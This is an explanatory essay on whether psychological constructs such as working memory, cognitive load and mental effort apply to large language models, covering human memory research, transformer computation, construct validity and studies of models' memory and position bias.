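# Do human cognitive constructs such as cognitive load apply to language models?

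## Human working memory, load and effort, and how a language model computes

A cognitive construct is a property of the mind, such as working-memory capacity, that psychologists cannot observe directly and so infer from a pattern of measurements. Large language models are neural networks, trained on very large amounts of text, that write by predicting one piece of text after another. Researchers now often describe these models using constructs developed for people. They write that a long prompt overloads a model's working memory, that a muddled prompt raises its cognitive load, or that a model puts more effort into a harder problem. Such a statement can be a claim about how the model works or only a comparison. Readers need some knowledge of what the constructs mean in people and how a model computes to tell which it is and whether it is true.

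### Working memory

Working memory is the small amount of information a person holds ready for use while doing a task. For example, someone who reads a six-digit login code on a phone relies on working memory to remember it for the few seconds before typing it into a laptop.

The best-known figure for the size of working memory comes from the psychologist George Miller's 1956 article *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*. Miller wanted to know whether memory is limited by the number of items or by the amount of information they carry. The limit applied to the number of items, almost regardless of how much information each one carried. People can repeat about seven decimal digits, which carry about 3.3 bits each, or 23 bits in total (one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). A word drawn at random from a list of 1,000 carries about 10 bits, so a limit of 23 bits would allow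 only two or three such words. But when an experimenter named Hayes read lists aloud at one item per second, people recalled about five words, and about nine binary digits.

Miller called these items chunks. A chunk is a group of items that a person stores and handles as a single unit, and practice makes chunks larger. A beginner at Morse code hears every dit and dah separately, then starts to hear letters, and later whole words. Miller reports that the psychologist Sidney Smith trained himself to rename binary digits in groups of three, so that 101 000 100 111 001 110 becomes 5 0 4 7 1 6. Smith could hold 12 of the renamed digits, which gave him 36 binary digits, and larger groups took him to about 40, although the number of chunks he could hold had not grown. Miller suspected that the recurrence of the number seven across different experiments was a coincidence.

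The estimate has since come down. Cowan (2000), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argued that a span of seven reflects both a smaller store and what people gain by rehearsing and grouping items. Experimenters can measure the store alone only by preventing both, for instance by showing too many items at once or by making people repeat a single word aloud while they listen. Under those conditions the average is about four chunks. Cowan's example of a chunk uses the string "fbicbsibmirs", which is twelve letters but only four chunks to an American who notices FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS. Psychologists still disagree about whether the limit reflects the number of items, the passage of time or interference between items.

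A store with four places would not be working memory in the full sense, because something has to use what it holds. Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch reached this view in the 1970s by filling people's short-term memory with irrelevant material and then giving them reasoning, comprehension and learning tasks. A full load impaired performance only moderately, and a small load had little or no effect (Hitch, Allen and Baddeley, 2024, *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on*). They concluded that the short-term store was only one part of the system.

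Their model at first had three parts. A phonological loop briefly holds speech-like material, which silent repetition refreshes. A visuospatial sketchpad does the same for images and locations. A central executive directs attention between these stores and the task. Evidence for separating the two stores came from experiments in which following a moving spot of light with a stylus disrupted a spatial memory task but not a verbal one. *Developing the Concept of Working Memory* (Baddeley, 2021) describes a fourth part, added later, called the episodic buffer, which combines information from several sources and makes it available to consciousness. *Awareness as the heart of working memory* (Allen, Baddeley and Hitch, 2026) renames this part the "awareness buffer" and places it at the centre of the model.

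The central executive, which is meant to explain control, has always been the weak point of the working memory model. Hitch and colleagues concede that early critics could dismiss it as little more than a label for a small person inside the head. Anyone who looks for working memory in a machine has the same problem, because finding where the machine keeps information accounts for the stores but doesn't explain the control.

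### Load, schemas and effort

Cognitive load is the demand a task places on working memory. John Sweller, an educational psychologist, built a theory of teaching on this idea in the 1980s. *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design* (Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas, 2019) describes the theory's present form, which distinguishes three kinds of load.

Intrinsic load comes from the task itself and depends chiefly on how many elements a person must consider together, which Sweller calls element interactivity. *Learning English as a Foreign Language Writing Skills in Collaborative Settings*, which applies the theory to language teaching, contrasts a vocabulary list with a piece of writing. A student can learn the words on the list one at a time, so even a long list has low interactivity and imposes little intrinsic load. To write a paragraph, the same student has to coordinate vocabulary,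 grammar and argument at once.

Extraneous load comes from how someone presents the task. Assembly instructions for a simple bookcase add this kind of load if they print the drawing on one page and the key to its parts on another. Sweller and colleagues give a school physics problem in which a car accelerates evenly from rest for one minute, reaches 2 km per minute, and students must find how far it has travelled. Beginners tend to work backwards from the goal, so they have to keep in mind the current state, the goal, the gap between them and any step that might close it. If the teacher instead asks them to calculate as many values as they can, they no longer have to search backwards, even though the physics is the same.

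Germane load is the working memory that a person spends on learning. When the instructor turns off the radio, a learner driver has more of it available for the feel of the clutch. Germane load is the least secure of the three kinds of load. In 1998 Sweller and his co-authors thought that it took the place of extraneous load, so better instruction should have left the total unchanged, but many studies found that the total fell. They now treat germane load as the share of working memory that goes to the intrinsic part of the task, not as a separate load. *From Cognitive Load Theory to Collaborative Cognitive Load Theory* quotes another researcher in the field, Kalyuga, who argued that the concept may be redundant. So a proposal that attributes three kinds of load to a language model may be copying a distinction that researchers have partly abandoned for people.

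Learning builds schemas, which are organised bodies of knowledge in long-term memory that let a person treat many elements as one. *The Memory Paradox* (Oakley, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog schema, which combines details such as four legs, fur and barking from many past encounters. This lasting knowledge differs from a chunk, which is the single unit that a schema lets a person hold in mind at a given moment.

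Schemas also make load depend on who is doing the task. For example, a fluent reader takes in the printed word "characteristics" as one element, but someone just learning to read English sees interacting squiggles that may fill working memory. Sweller and colleagues conclude that measures of complexity that ignore the person's knowledge are "largely useless". If the same holds for models, the load of a prompt depends on what the model has learned as well as on the prompt itself.

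New information has to pass through working memory, which can hold only a few elements at once. When a task requires more new elements than it can hold, performance and learning suffer. Schemas reduce the load because a whole schema counts as one element. Sweller and colleagues even hold that the limits effectively disappear for well-organised knowledge from long-term memory. They draw on Adriaan de Groot's work on chess, which attributed players' skill to their memory of board positions and the best moves for each.

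The terms in cognitive load theory depend on each other for their meaning. Load is the demand on a working memory with limited capacity, and schemas help because they free up some of that capacity. The theory predicts that a model will make more errors on longer prompts, but finding this effect isn't enough to show that the model has such a memory or that schemas free up space in it.

Mental effort is the control a person commits to a task. People can adjust how much they exert, and they tend to avoid it. For example, most people can divide a restaurant bill by seven in their heads, but most use a phone instead. Load is what the task demands and effort is what the person puts in, so they don't always rise together. Learners try harder as a task gets harder, up to the most effort they are willing to make. Past that point, or when success looks impossible, they reduce their effort or give up,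 even though the load is still high.

### One token through a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose the text so far is "Anna lives in Oslo. Ben lives in Rome. Anna lives in", and we follow the last token, "in".

The model first looks up the token's embedding in a table. The embedding is a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. At this stage the vector for the last "in" contains no information about Anna or Oslo. It is the initial value of the residual stream, the running vector at each text position that every layer reads from and adds to.

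Each layer then does two things. The first is attention. An attention head is a component that scores earlier positions in the text and copies in a weighted mix of their content. From the current vector the head computes a query q, and from every position j up to and including the current one it computes a key k_j and a value v_j. The weight on position j is

weight_j = exp(q·k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q·k_m / √d)

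where d is the length of the key vectors and the sum runs over all the positions m that the head can read. The head's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. The weights add up to one, so a position can gain weight only if others lose it. Psychology supplied the name "attention", but the operation is a weighted average.

In the example, heads in early layers might copy "Anna" into the vector at the last "in" and mark the vector at "Oslo" as belonging with Anna. A head in a later layer can then give "Oslo" a high weight and "Rome" a low one, and copy Oslo's content into the vector at the last "in". The second operation in each layer is a small feed-forward network, which transforms the vector at each position separately. The model adds the results of both operations to the residual stream and passes the stream to the next layer. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 96 such layers.

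After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. "Oslo" might get 0.9 and "Rome" 0.04. The software picks a token, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the new token.

A language model can read only what is in its context window, the text it can take in at once, including what it has written so far. Some current models have windows of a million tokens or more. By design, nothing inside the window fades. The keys and values for "Oslo" stay exactly as the model first computed them, because attention runs only backwards, so later text cannot alter them.

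In the standard design, a language model uses a fixed number of layers per token, so it runs the same sequence of layers to produce the next token after "2 + 2 =" as after "17 × 24 =". It can run more layers in sequence only by writing more tokens, as it does in a chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. A model that writes "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68" has made many extra passes through its layers, and later passes can read the two partial results.

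Finally, the weights, the numbers that store what the model learned in training, do not change while it answers. If a user defines a made-up word, the model can use it for as long as the definition stays in the context window. Products that appear to remember a user between conversations typically save text and insert it into the context window of later conversations.

### Digit span and the n-back task

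Psychologists have many tests of working memory, and researchers have given two of the simplest to language models.

In a digit-span test, the experimenter reads out digits, about one per second, and the person repeats them in order. The lists get longer until the person fails. Someone might hear 7 1 4 8 2 6 3 and repeat it correctly, then hear 3 9 1 6 4 8 2 5 and answer 3 9 1 4 6 8 2 5, swapping the 6 and the 4. If they also get a second list of eight wrong, their span is seven. The digits must be gone by the time the person answers. Cowan excludes from his capacity estimates any procedure that leaves the items in view during recall. A list typed into a prompt does not meet this condition, because it is still there when the model answers.

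The n-back task presents a continuous stream of items, and for each one the person says whether it matches the item n places earlier. With n = 2 a short run looks like this:

| Position | Letter | Letter two back | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | none | no match |
| 2 | K | none | no match |
| 3 | T | T | match |
| 4 | R | K | no match |
| 5 | K | T | no match (lure) |
| 6 | R | R | match |
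| 7 | R | K | no match (lure) |

A lure is an item that matches an earlier item at the wrong distance. The K at position 5 appeared three places earlier, and the R at position 7 appeared one place earlier, so both look familiar and can lead a person to answer "match" wrongly. Researchers often score the task with d′, which measures how well responses separate matches from non-matches, corrected for a bias towards one answer. The correction is needed because a person who said "match" every time would catch every real match without telling matches from non-matches.

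In the n-back task, the person must drop the oldest item after each letter, add the newest and shift the order of the rest. Cowan says this updating is why the task is hard even at n = 3, which is below his limit of four chunks, and he leaves the task out of his estimates of pure capacity. A poor n-back score can therefore result from difficulty with updating as well as from limited capacity.

### Candidates for a counterpart

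In *United Minds or Isolated Agents*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) define a model's working memory as its "attention budget", a limited ability to hold, filter and process what is active in the context window. They define its cognitive load as the demand that the prompt places on that budget. They measured load indirectly, by how widely the model spreads its attention and how well it predicts the correct answer. They present these definitions as a functional analogy and do not claim that humans and models share the same mechanism.

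Other translations are just as easy to propose, but each fits only in part. The context window keeps information available during a task, as working memory does, but it is enormous by human standards. The residual stream at one position has a fixed size, but the model has one at every position and can draw on earlier ones through attention. A longer chain of thought uses more computation, which resembles effort, but it isn't clear that the model avoids using more electricity. Trained weights hold organised knowledge, as long-term memory does, but this doesn't show that the knowledge packs many elements into one. It is therefore an open question which quantity in a model, if any, corresponds to each human construct.

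## What it would take for a psychological construct to apply to a model

Suppose a language model answers fewer questions correctly after someone adds irrelevant sentences to the prompt, and a researcher writes that the sentences raised its cognitive load. The researcher could mean any of three things. One is that the model shows the same behavioural effect as people, who also tend to do worse when instructions contain irrelevant material. Another is that the effect arises in a similar way, with the extra sentences using up some limited resource that the model needs for the question. Or the researcher may just be using "cognitive load" as a convenient label for whatever makes a prompt hard.

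These claims need different evidence. An experimenter can establish the behavioural effect by giving people and models the same kind of material. A claim about how the model computes requires measuring what happens inside it. A label only has to be useful, for instance by helping someone write better prompts, but it misleads readers who take it as a stronger claim. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, points out that people understand a word like "reasoning" the same way for a model as for a person, so they expect the model to have the other abilities that usually accompany reasoning.

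### The level at which a mechanism could be shared

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of describing a system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents the information and what steps it takes. The implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps, such as neurons or computer chips.

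In the n-back task with n = 2, people and models have to find the same matches. A person has to keep updating the last two letters in mind, but a transformer could have an attention head that always attends to the letter two positions back in the context window, so it wouldn't need to hold or update anything. The two algorithms could even produce the same mistakes. When a letter matches a recent one that isn't two positions back, a person may respond "match" because the letter feels familiar, and a model may do so because the head puts some of its weight on the wrong position.

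The claim that a model computes an effect in a similar way to humans is therefore a claim about the algorithmic level. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue that physical differences between brains and computers shouldn't decide whether a construct applies to a model. If the definition of working memory included neurons, no program running on silicon could have it, whatever experiments found.

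### Three accounts of construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct its users say it measures. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) set out the idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* because psychologists often have nothing definite to check a test against. An employer can check a typing test against typing at work, but nobody can observe anxiety directly to check an anxiety test.

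They imagine a test whose scores correlate at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they learn they have failed an exam. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.) The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. The scores also correlate at .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the student is and at .68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. Ambition should be related to vocational aims, so anxiety is the better interpretation.

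Cronbach and Meehl call the system of laws that links a construct to observations and to other constructs a nomological network. The construct gets its meaning from its place in that network, and researchers have to state the network clearly enough for others to reject it. If one psychologist counts only open attacks on other people as "aggressiveness" and another also counts repressed hostility, the same evidence can persuade the first that a test doesn't measure aggressiveness and the second that it does. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists test such networks, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

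Samuel Messick, and later Michael Kane, shifted attention from the test to the conclusions people draw from its scores. On their account, researchers have to justify each interpretation and use of a score. For example, a digit-span score might support a statement about how many digits someone can repeat, but not a decision about which pupils need extra help.

The causal account is stricter. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) holds that a test is valid for measuring an attribute only if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. A mercury thermometer meets this standard because a rise in temperature makes the mercury expand.

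Freiesleben argues that the nomological account suits research on language models best. The causal account would require researchers to show that something like reasoning exists inside a model, and studies of models' internals have mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition. The inferential account doesn't require this, but it gives little help in working out what reasoning is. A nomological network gives more guidance. For example, psychologists expect people's reasoning scores to rise with their working-memory scores and to be unrelated to their emotional intelligence, and researchers can test whether the same is true across many models. They can also give one model far more tests than a person would be willing to take.

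Borsboom objects to this approach because "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben concedes that a good fit with the network doesn't establish a cause, but he replies that real causes would produce systematic correlations, so the fit is at least necessary. A poor fit is harder to interpret, because either the test or the theory could be flawed. He would usually suspect the test first, since researchers who build benchmarks for models have only recently begun to validate them carefully.

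His preference makes sense for something as broad as reasoning, but claims about load, or about how many items a model can hold, are narrower. Researchers can also do an experiment on models that psychologists cannot do on people. They can alter some of a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, and then run exactly the same prompt again. It would be odd to settle for correlations when that experiment is possible.

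### Five tests

Together, the three accounts suggest five tests of whether a construct applies to a model:

1. The manipulation changes behaviour. If irrelevant sentences raise load, adding them should lower accuracy.
2. An independently measured internal quantity tracks the manipulation. Researchers have to measure it without using the model's right and wrong answers, or they will be explaining the errors by the errors.
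3. That quantity is distinct from difficulty and text length. It should still differ between two prompts that are equally long and contain equally hard questions, if only one of them imposes the load.
4. Changing the quantity changes behaviour. Lowering it inside the model, with the prompt unchanged, should bring accuracy back up.
5. The construct relates to other constructs as theory says. Load, for instance, should do less harm on material for which the model has already learned schemas.

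The spread of attention, which Shang and colleagues used as one sign of load, shows why length matters. A common measure of spread is entropy,

H = −Σ_j w_j log₂ w_j

where w_j is the weight that an attention head puts on position j. Entropy is highest when the head weights all n positions equally, and it then equals log₂ n, which is about 6.6 bits for 100 tokens and 10 bits for 1,000. Irrelevant sentences can therefore raise entropy simply by making the prompt longer. A fair comparison would use a control prompt of the same length. If entropy was still higher with the irrelevant sentences, the researcher could narrow the head's attention artificially and see whether the model's accuracy recovered. If it did not, the wide spread was probably a by-product of whatever caused the errors.

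A change in behaviour is enough to show that models and people share an effect. Evidence about the internal quantity can show that a mechanism in the model produces the effect. Researchers would also need evidence that the algorithms match to call it the same mechanism as in people. The construct's relations with other constructs help researchers decide whether to use the human term for the mechanism. A term may still be a useful label without any of this evidence.

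### Cognitive load in people

Even in people, cognitive load doesn't comfortably pass all five tests. In *Cognitive load theory, educational research, and instructional design*, de Jong (2009) examined the field's 35 most cited articles and a selection of newer ones. He accepts that working memory is limited and that the way teachers present material affects learning. But some of the effects depend on experimental conditions. For example, many studies found that people learn more from pictures with spoken words than with written ones. The main exceptions were studies in which learners could set their own pace, as they usually can outside a laboratory.

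Cognitive load is harder to measure than to change. The most common method comes from the educational psychologist Fred Paas, who in 1992 asked learners to rate their mental effort on a nine-point scale from "very, very low" to "very, very high". Later researchers used scales with five to 100 points, and some asked about difficulty instead of effort, although the two questions can give opposite results. Ratings are also hard to compare across studies. The best group in one study rated its load at about 3 out of 7, higher than the worst group in another study, which rated its load at 2.5 out of 7. Paas's own experiment found no difference in rated effort during practice between teaching methods that led to different results.

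A secondary task measures load without relying on what people report. The learner studies a lesson while reacting as fast as possible to a simple signal, such as a change in screen colour. Slower reactions suggest that the lesson is taking up more of the learner's capacity. This method measures load while the person is learning, but de Jong found that researchers seldom used it. The theory depends on the idea of overload, but neither method can identify it, because nobody knows what rating or reaction time marks the point at which working memory is full.

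Many studies did not measure load directly. They inferred from poor test results that load was too high, then used the high load to explain those results. Distinguishing good (germane) load from bad (extraneous) load makes this circular reasoning harder to break, because a researcher can call extra reported load germane if learners do better and extraneous if they do worse. When students who worked on varied practice problems reported more load and later did better on new kinds of problem, Sweller and his co-authors attributed the benefit to germane load. Another study of varied practice found the same benefit without any increase in reported load. De Jong calls one definition of the two kinds of load "tautological" and concludes that the theory is "hard or even impossible to falsify". Mayer (2009) responded in *Seeking a science of instruction*, calling the critique thought-provoking and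 discussing its strengths and limitations.

Researchers dispute whether germane load is distinct from the other kinds of cognitive load. De Jong objects that the theory defines intrinsic load as a property of the material but germane load as something the learner does, so it is unclear how the two could be added together. Material imposes no load until someone processes it, and that processing looks much like the learning that germane load is meant to describe. Kalyuga (2011), in *Cognitive Load Theory*, questions the concept because of this overlap. Researchers have asked learners separate questions about each kind of load, but the results were inconsistent, and de Jong doubts that learners can tell the kinds apart.

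The evidence on causes and on related constructs is better, though still thin. Baddeley and Hitch's experiments on people whose short-term memory was full came close to changing load directly. Load should also do more harm to people with less working memory. In one study that de Jong describes, an unsegmented multimedia lesson was especially bad for students with low working-memory capacity, but researchers in this field hardly ever measured that capacity.

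All this limits what a comparison with models can show. If some quantity in a model correlated with people's ratings of effort on the same problems, the correlation would be only as informative as the ratings, which may partly reflect difficulty or time spent. A score meant to separate germane from intrinsic load in a model would have no agreed human measurement to match. It would also be unfair to reject the analogy for lack of a kind of evidence that psychologists have never found in people.

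### Reading too much into success or failure

Even when a construct is measured well, researchers can misread the scores by confusing performance with competence. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour on a task meets a standard of success, and competence is its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats in an exam can perform well without being competent, while panic can make a competent student perform badly.

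A model may score well on a published psychological test by reproducing answers it saw in training, so a high score doesn't show that it succeeds the way a person would. Millière and Rathkopf contrast a system that has memorised a huge table of sums with one that has learned a general method of addition. Both can do well on familiar sums, but only the second is competent, because it can handle new ones. They also warn that researchers can sometimes read information from a network's activations even though the network makes little use of it, so finding it there isn't enough to show that it affects the model's answers.

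The opposite mistake is to treat every failure as a lack of ability. Millière and Rathkopf call this "auxiliary oversight" because it ignores auxiliary factors, which can impair performance but aren't part of the ability being tested. In one comparison, people beat language models at matching subjects and verbs in deeply nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no examples. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

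A model may also fail because it has too little computation. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat some of its processing before it answers. Its task was to complete a sentence about someone who was putting glow sticks in jars to make lamps, but had to buy larger jars because something was "too big". After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars", and after more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". A test that allowed only a few repetitions would have missed this ability.

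They also criticise "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a model lacks real competence whenever its method differs from a person's. A model that adds by an unusual but general method can still add. Similarly, a model could have a good memory that isn't human working memory, so researchers can credit it with the ability and still find that the construct doesn't apply.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested whether auxiliary demands hurt weaker models most. They borrowed the question from research on children, who may fail a task because they don't understand what the experimenter is asking. They used 13 openly available models from five families, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). None had been further trained to follow instructions. Each model did every task in a more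 demanding and a less demanding form.

On two reasoning tasks, the demanding form required the model to write the answer, while the easier form compared the probabilities it gave to a fixed set of answers. One task was to continue patterns of digits. The other used problems with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, the coat may seem to cost $3, but the correct price is $1.50.

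In the other two tasks, Hu and Frank compared asking the model a question about language with measuring its probabilities directly. To test word prediction, they measured the probability the model assigned to the last word of a passage, either straight after the passage or after a prompt asking which word was most likely to come next. To test grammar, they used pairs of sentences such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". They either checked which sentence the model assigned a higher probability or asked it to choose between sentence 1 and sentence 2, using both orders.

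They called the advantage of the easier form the "demand gap". For tasks scored as right or wrong, they measured it as a difference in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the model's accuracy. For example, a model that scored 80% on the easier form and 50% on the harder one would have a gap of about 1.39.

The gap shrank as models got larger. The interaction between size and method was statistically significant for digit patterns (z = 2.631, p = 0.009), grammar (z = 1.995, p = 0.046) and word prediction (t = 7.654, p = 0.005), but not for the problems with tempting answers, where larger models strongly preferred the tempting answer. The Pythia family showed little change with size on three of the four tasks. Hu and Frank also tested OLMo 7B at ten points in its training. On both tasks they tried, digit patterns and word prediction, the ability appeared earlier with the easier form.

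Guessing could explain part of the digit-pattern result. A model that picks at random from a short list will sometimes be right, while one that writes random digits almost never will, so even a model with no ability would show a gap. The word-prediction result, the strongest of the four, doesn't have this problem because it compares the probability of the same word under both methods. Hu and Frank used only one prompt for each of the two questions about language. Their models were small or mid-sized by today's standards, so the experiments don't show how large the gap is in the strongest current models.

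Auxiliary demands are harder to identify in memory tests. Having to remember several things at once or hold back a response can hide children's other abilities. An experimenter can treat these demands as a nuisance when testing grammar, but may be trying to measure them when testing working memory. Understanding the instructions is more clearly auxiliary, since a model may do badly on the n-back task because it misunderstood the task.

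## The context window as a memory store

People usually use "working memory" in a language model to mean its context window. If the comparison is accurate, the window should have a limit similar to that of human working memory, which holds about four chunks, or at least fail in similar ways.

### The key-value cache

Each time a model produces a token, its attention heads need the keys and values of every earlier position. Since these numbers never change, the software saves them and reads them back. Engineers call this saved material the key-value cache, and its size is simple to work out:

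bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The 2 is there because each position has a key and a value. The head dimension is the length of each of these vectors. Key-value heads are the separate sets of keys and values in a layer. A layer can have fewer of them than attention heads because several attention heads can share a set.

Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer and a head dimension of 128, and it normally uses 2 bytes per number. Each head stores a key and a value for every token, so each token takes up 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB. A 1,000-token prompt takes up 125 MiB, and a full window of 131,072 tokens takes up 16 GiB.

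The cache has no slots and grows with each token. If each digit of a list is one token, an eighth digit adds another 128 KiB and leaves the first seven unchanged. People can hold more by grouping items into familiar chunks, but a familiar phrase takes up as much of the cache as the same number of unrelated tokens.

The context window has an upper limit, which depends on how developers trained the model and how much hardware they will pay for. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) lists windows of a million tokens for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and 256,000 for Kimi K2.6.

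In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 lists of facts about how strongly drugs bind to their targets, many of them nearly identical, and asked for particular values. The model answered every question correctly with lists of 10 to 7,000 facts, the longest of which filled 97.5% of its context window. At 8,000 facts the prompt was too long and the request failed. This differs from human memory, since a person given a few items too many still recalls some of them.

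Zahn and Chana advocate a rival kind of storage, so a perfect score for the ordinary context window goes against their own case. But GPT-4o scored 0% at 3,000 facts, or roughly 81,000 tokens. That was well inside its window, so text can fit in the cache without the model being able to use it.

### The same memory tests for people and models

In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine language models. Some were standard laboratory tests, such as digit span, reverse digit span and the n-back task. Others were closer to everyday memory, such as retelling a short story, describing routes on a map that was no longer visible, and working out how to make an object from crafting recipes studied earlier.

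All nine models came close to a perfect score on all ten tasks. They recalled lists of up to 20 digits without error, while people averaged 6.88 digits. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and the much smaller Llama 3 8B, so a model didn't need to be large to do well.

The people saw the digits one at a time and then had to remember them, while the models could still read theirs in the context window. The results therefore don't show that models have a working memory three times the size of a person's.

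Wang and colleagues wanted models that could stand in for real users, such as students, who forget things. They measured how closely the models' scores resembled people's with

humanlikeness = 1 − W

where W is the area between the cumulative distributions of the two sets of scores, after rescaling the possible scores to run from 0 to 1. If every person recalled 7 digits on a test with a maximum of 20 and every model recalled all 20, W would be 13/20 and humanlikeness 0.35.

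Asking the models to imitate people mostly failed. Telling them to act as participants in a psychology experiment did not change their humanlikeness on digit span. A second prompt, which added that people have limited memory and make mistakes, made a few models more humanlike on digit span, one of them by 0.55. But on a task that required tracking who lived in which city, both prompts made GPT-5.4 less humanlike, by 0.13. The prompts gave large and consistent gains across many models only on retelling a story.

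GPT-5.4 imitated people better on a working-memory test when the prompt included five participants' results from that test. Results from a different working-memory test barely helped. The model probably copied the pattern of scores for that one test rather than applying a general idea of limited memory.

Taking the text away worked better. Wang and colleagues gave each model an external store with four entries, a number they based on Cowan's estimate. The model read the material and wrote summaries into the store under labels such as "characters" or "theme". Once the store was full, it could add a summary only by overwriting or deleting an old one. It then answered the questions from the entries alone.

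This made the scores more like people's, by up to 0.61 on digit span and 0.26 on recognising words seen earlier. The gains were less reliable on longer texts. On questions about a Wikipedia passage, the gain was 0.29 for Llama 3 8B and zero for Claude Opus 4.6.

The models' mistakes still differed from people's. On digit span, models with the four-entry store often gave only the start of the list, such as 3 1 0 3 4 for 3 1 0 3 4 1 3 1. Models that were only given a prompt describing human memory limits tended to give a list of the right length with one or two wrong digits in the middle. Both patterns are unusual in people. After one wrong digit, the next was also wrong 71.2% of the time for people, 94.1% for models with the store and 56.1% for models with the prompt.

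So the usual context window lacks the human limit, and Wang and colleagues had to add one externally. Even with that limit, four entries are not equivalent to four chunks, because the model writes each entry freely and can put many items into it. The store may still help predict what people will remember. In a small test with fictional biographies, Llama 3 8B used the store to predict which of two texts readers would remember better. Its predictions matched the readers' results about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

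### Position in the text

The best-known resemblance between people and models is in how an item's position affects recall. When people study a list and recall it in any order, they do best on the first few items (the primacy effect) and the last few (the recency effect). Psychologists call this U-shaped pattern the serial-position curve. In *The Interference Gap* (2026), people recalled 78.3% of items in first position, 52.1% in tenth and 84.7% in twentieth.

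The classic explanation of primacy is that people silently rehearse the early words while later ones arrive, so the early words get the most repetition and are the most likely to reach long-term memory. The final words get little rehearsal but are still in short-term memory if recall begins at once. A delay should therefore harm recall of the final words most, and *Rapid Prototyping of Event-Driven Contextual Memory in the ACT-Up Cognitive Architecture* (2026) confirms that the recency effect shrinks when recall comes later.

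*Lost in the Middle* (2023), by Nelson Liu and colleagues, reported a similar curve in language models. They gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied the position of that document. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points when the document was in the middle. Liu and colleagues noted the resemblance to the human curve and called it surprising, because attention can technically retrieve any token in the window.

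Rehearsal can't explain the models' curve, because a transformer computes the keys and values for each token once and never refreshes them. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (2024) also rules out the feed-forward networks, which treat a document the same way wherever it appears. That leaves the causal mask and the position encoding, which are both parts of the attention calculation.

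The causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Suppose there are three tokens and every head gives equal weight to all the positions it can attend to. After one layer, the third token's vector is an equal mix of all three tokens, the second token's vector is half the first token and half the second, and the first token's vector contains only the first token. When the third token averages these vectors in the next layer, the result is 61% first token, 28% second and 11% third. After another layer, the first token's share is 79%.

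*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this result. In a simplified, attention-only transformer, the influence of the first token approaches 100% as the number of layers grows.

Position encoding tells the attention heads how far apart two tokens are, and it often works in the opposite direction. In the simplest version, the model subtracts m × distance from each attention score, so the weight on a token falls by a factor of e^−m for every token of distance. Wu and colleagues calculate that with both effects present, the most influential position is about

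x* = t / (e^m − 1)

tokens back, where t is the depth of the network. With m = 0.1 this is about 95 tokens at a depth of 10 and 190 at a depth of 20. Deeper networks therefore lean towards the beginning, and stronger position encoding makes them lean towards the end.

Real transformers also have a residual stream, which keeps adding each position's own content back in. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) shows mathematically that the mask and the residual stream together produce a U-shape before any training. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) also includes position encoding and finds broad, often U-shaped patterns.

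These results describe how much influence each position has, not how often a trained model answers correctly. Wu and colleagues trained small networks to match a query with one of eight labelled items. Accuracy followed a U-shape only when the answers in the training data were usually at the beginning or the end. The transformer's design tends to give some positions more influence than others, and training can strengthen or weaken this tendency.

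The most interesting case for a deeper resemblance to people comes from Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in another paper called *Lost in the Middle*. They trained models from scratch on lists of 64 items, using two tasks from memory research. Models that had to recall the whole list tended to start from the beginning, as people often do, while those that had to recall only the last few items did best on the most recent ones. Two versions of GPT-2 trained on both tasks developed a U-shaped curve. Llama 3.2 1B, the largest model they trained, stayed nearly perfect throughout, although it began recall from both ends of the list.

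Salvatore and colleagues argue that the curve is an adaptation to the demands of the training data, and some psychologists explain the human curve in a similar way. The two would then be similar at Marr's computational level, in what the system is for, but the algorithms still look different. In the models, primacy depended on attention sinks, early tokens that attract a large share of attention despite having little meaning. When Salvatore and colleagues disrupted the layers with strong sinks, the primacy effect disappeared and recall of the whole list got worse, but recall of the last few items hardly changed. T5, a transformer that reads its input in both directions, showed no primacy.

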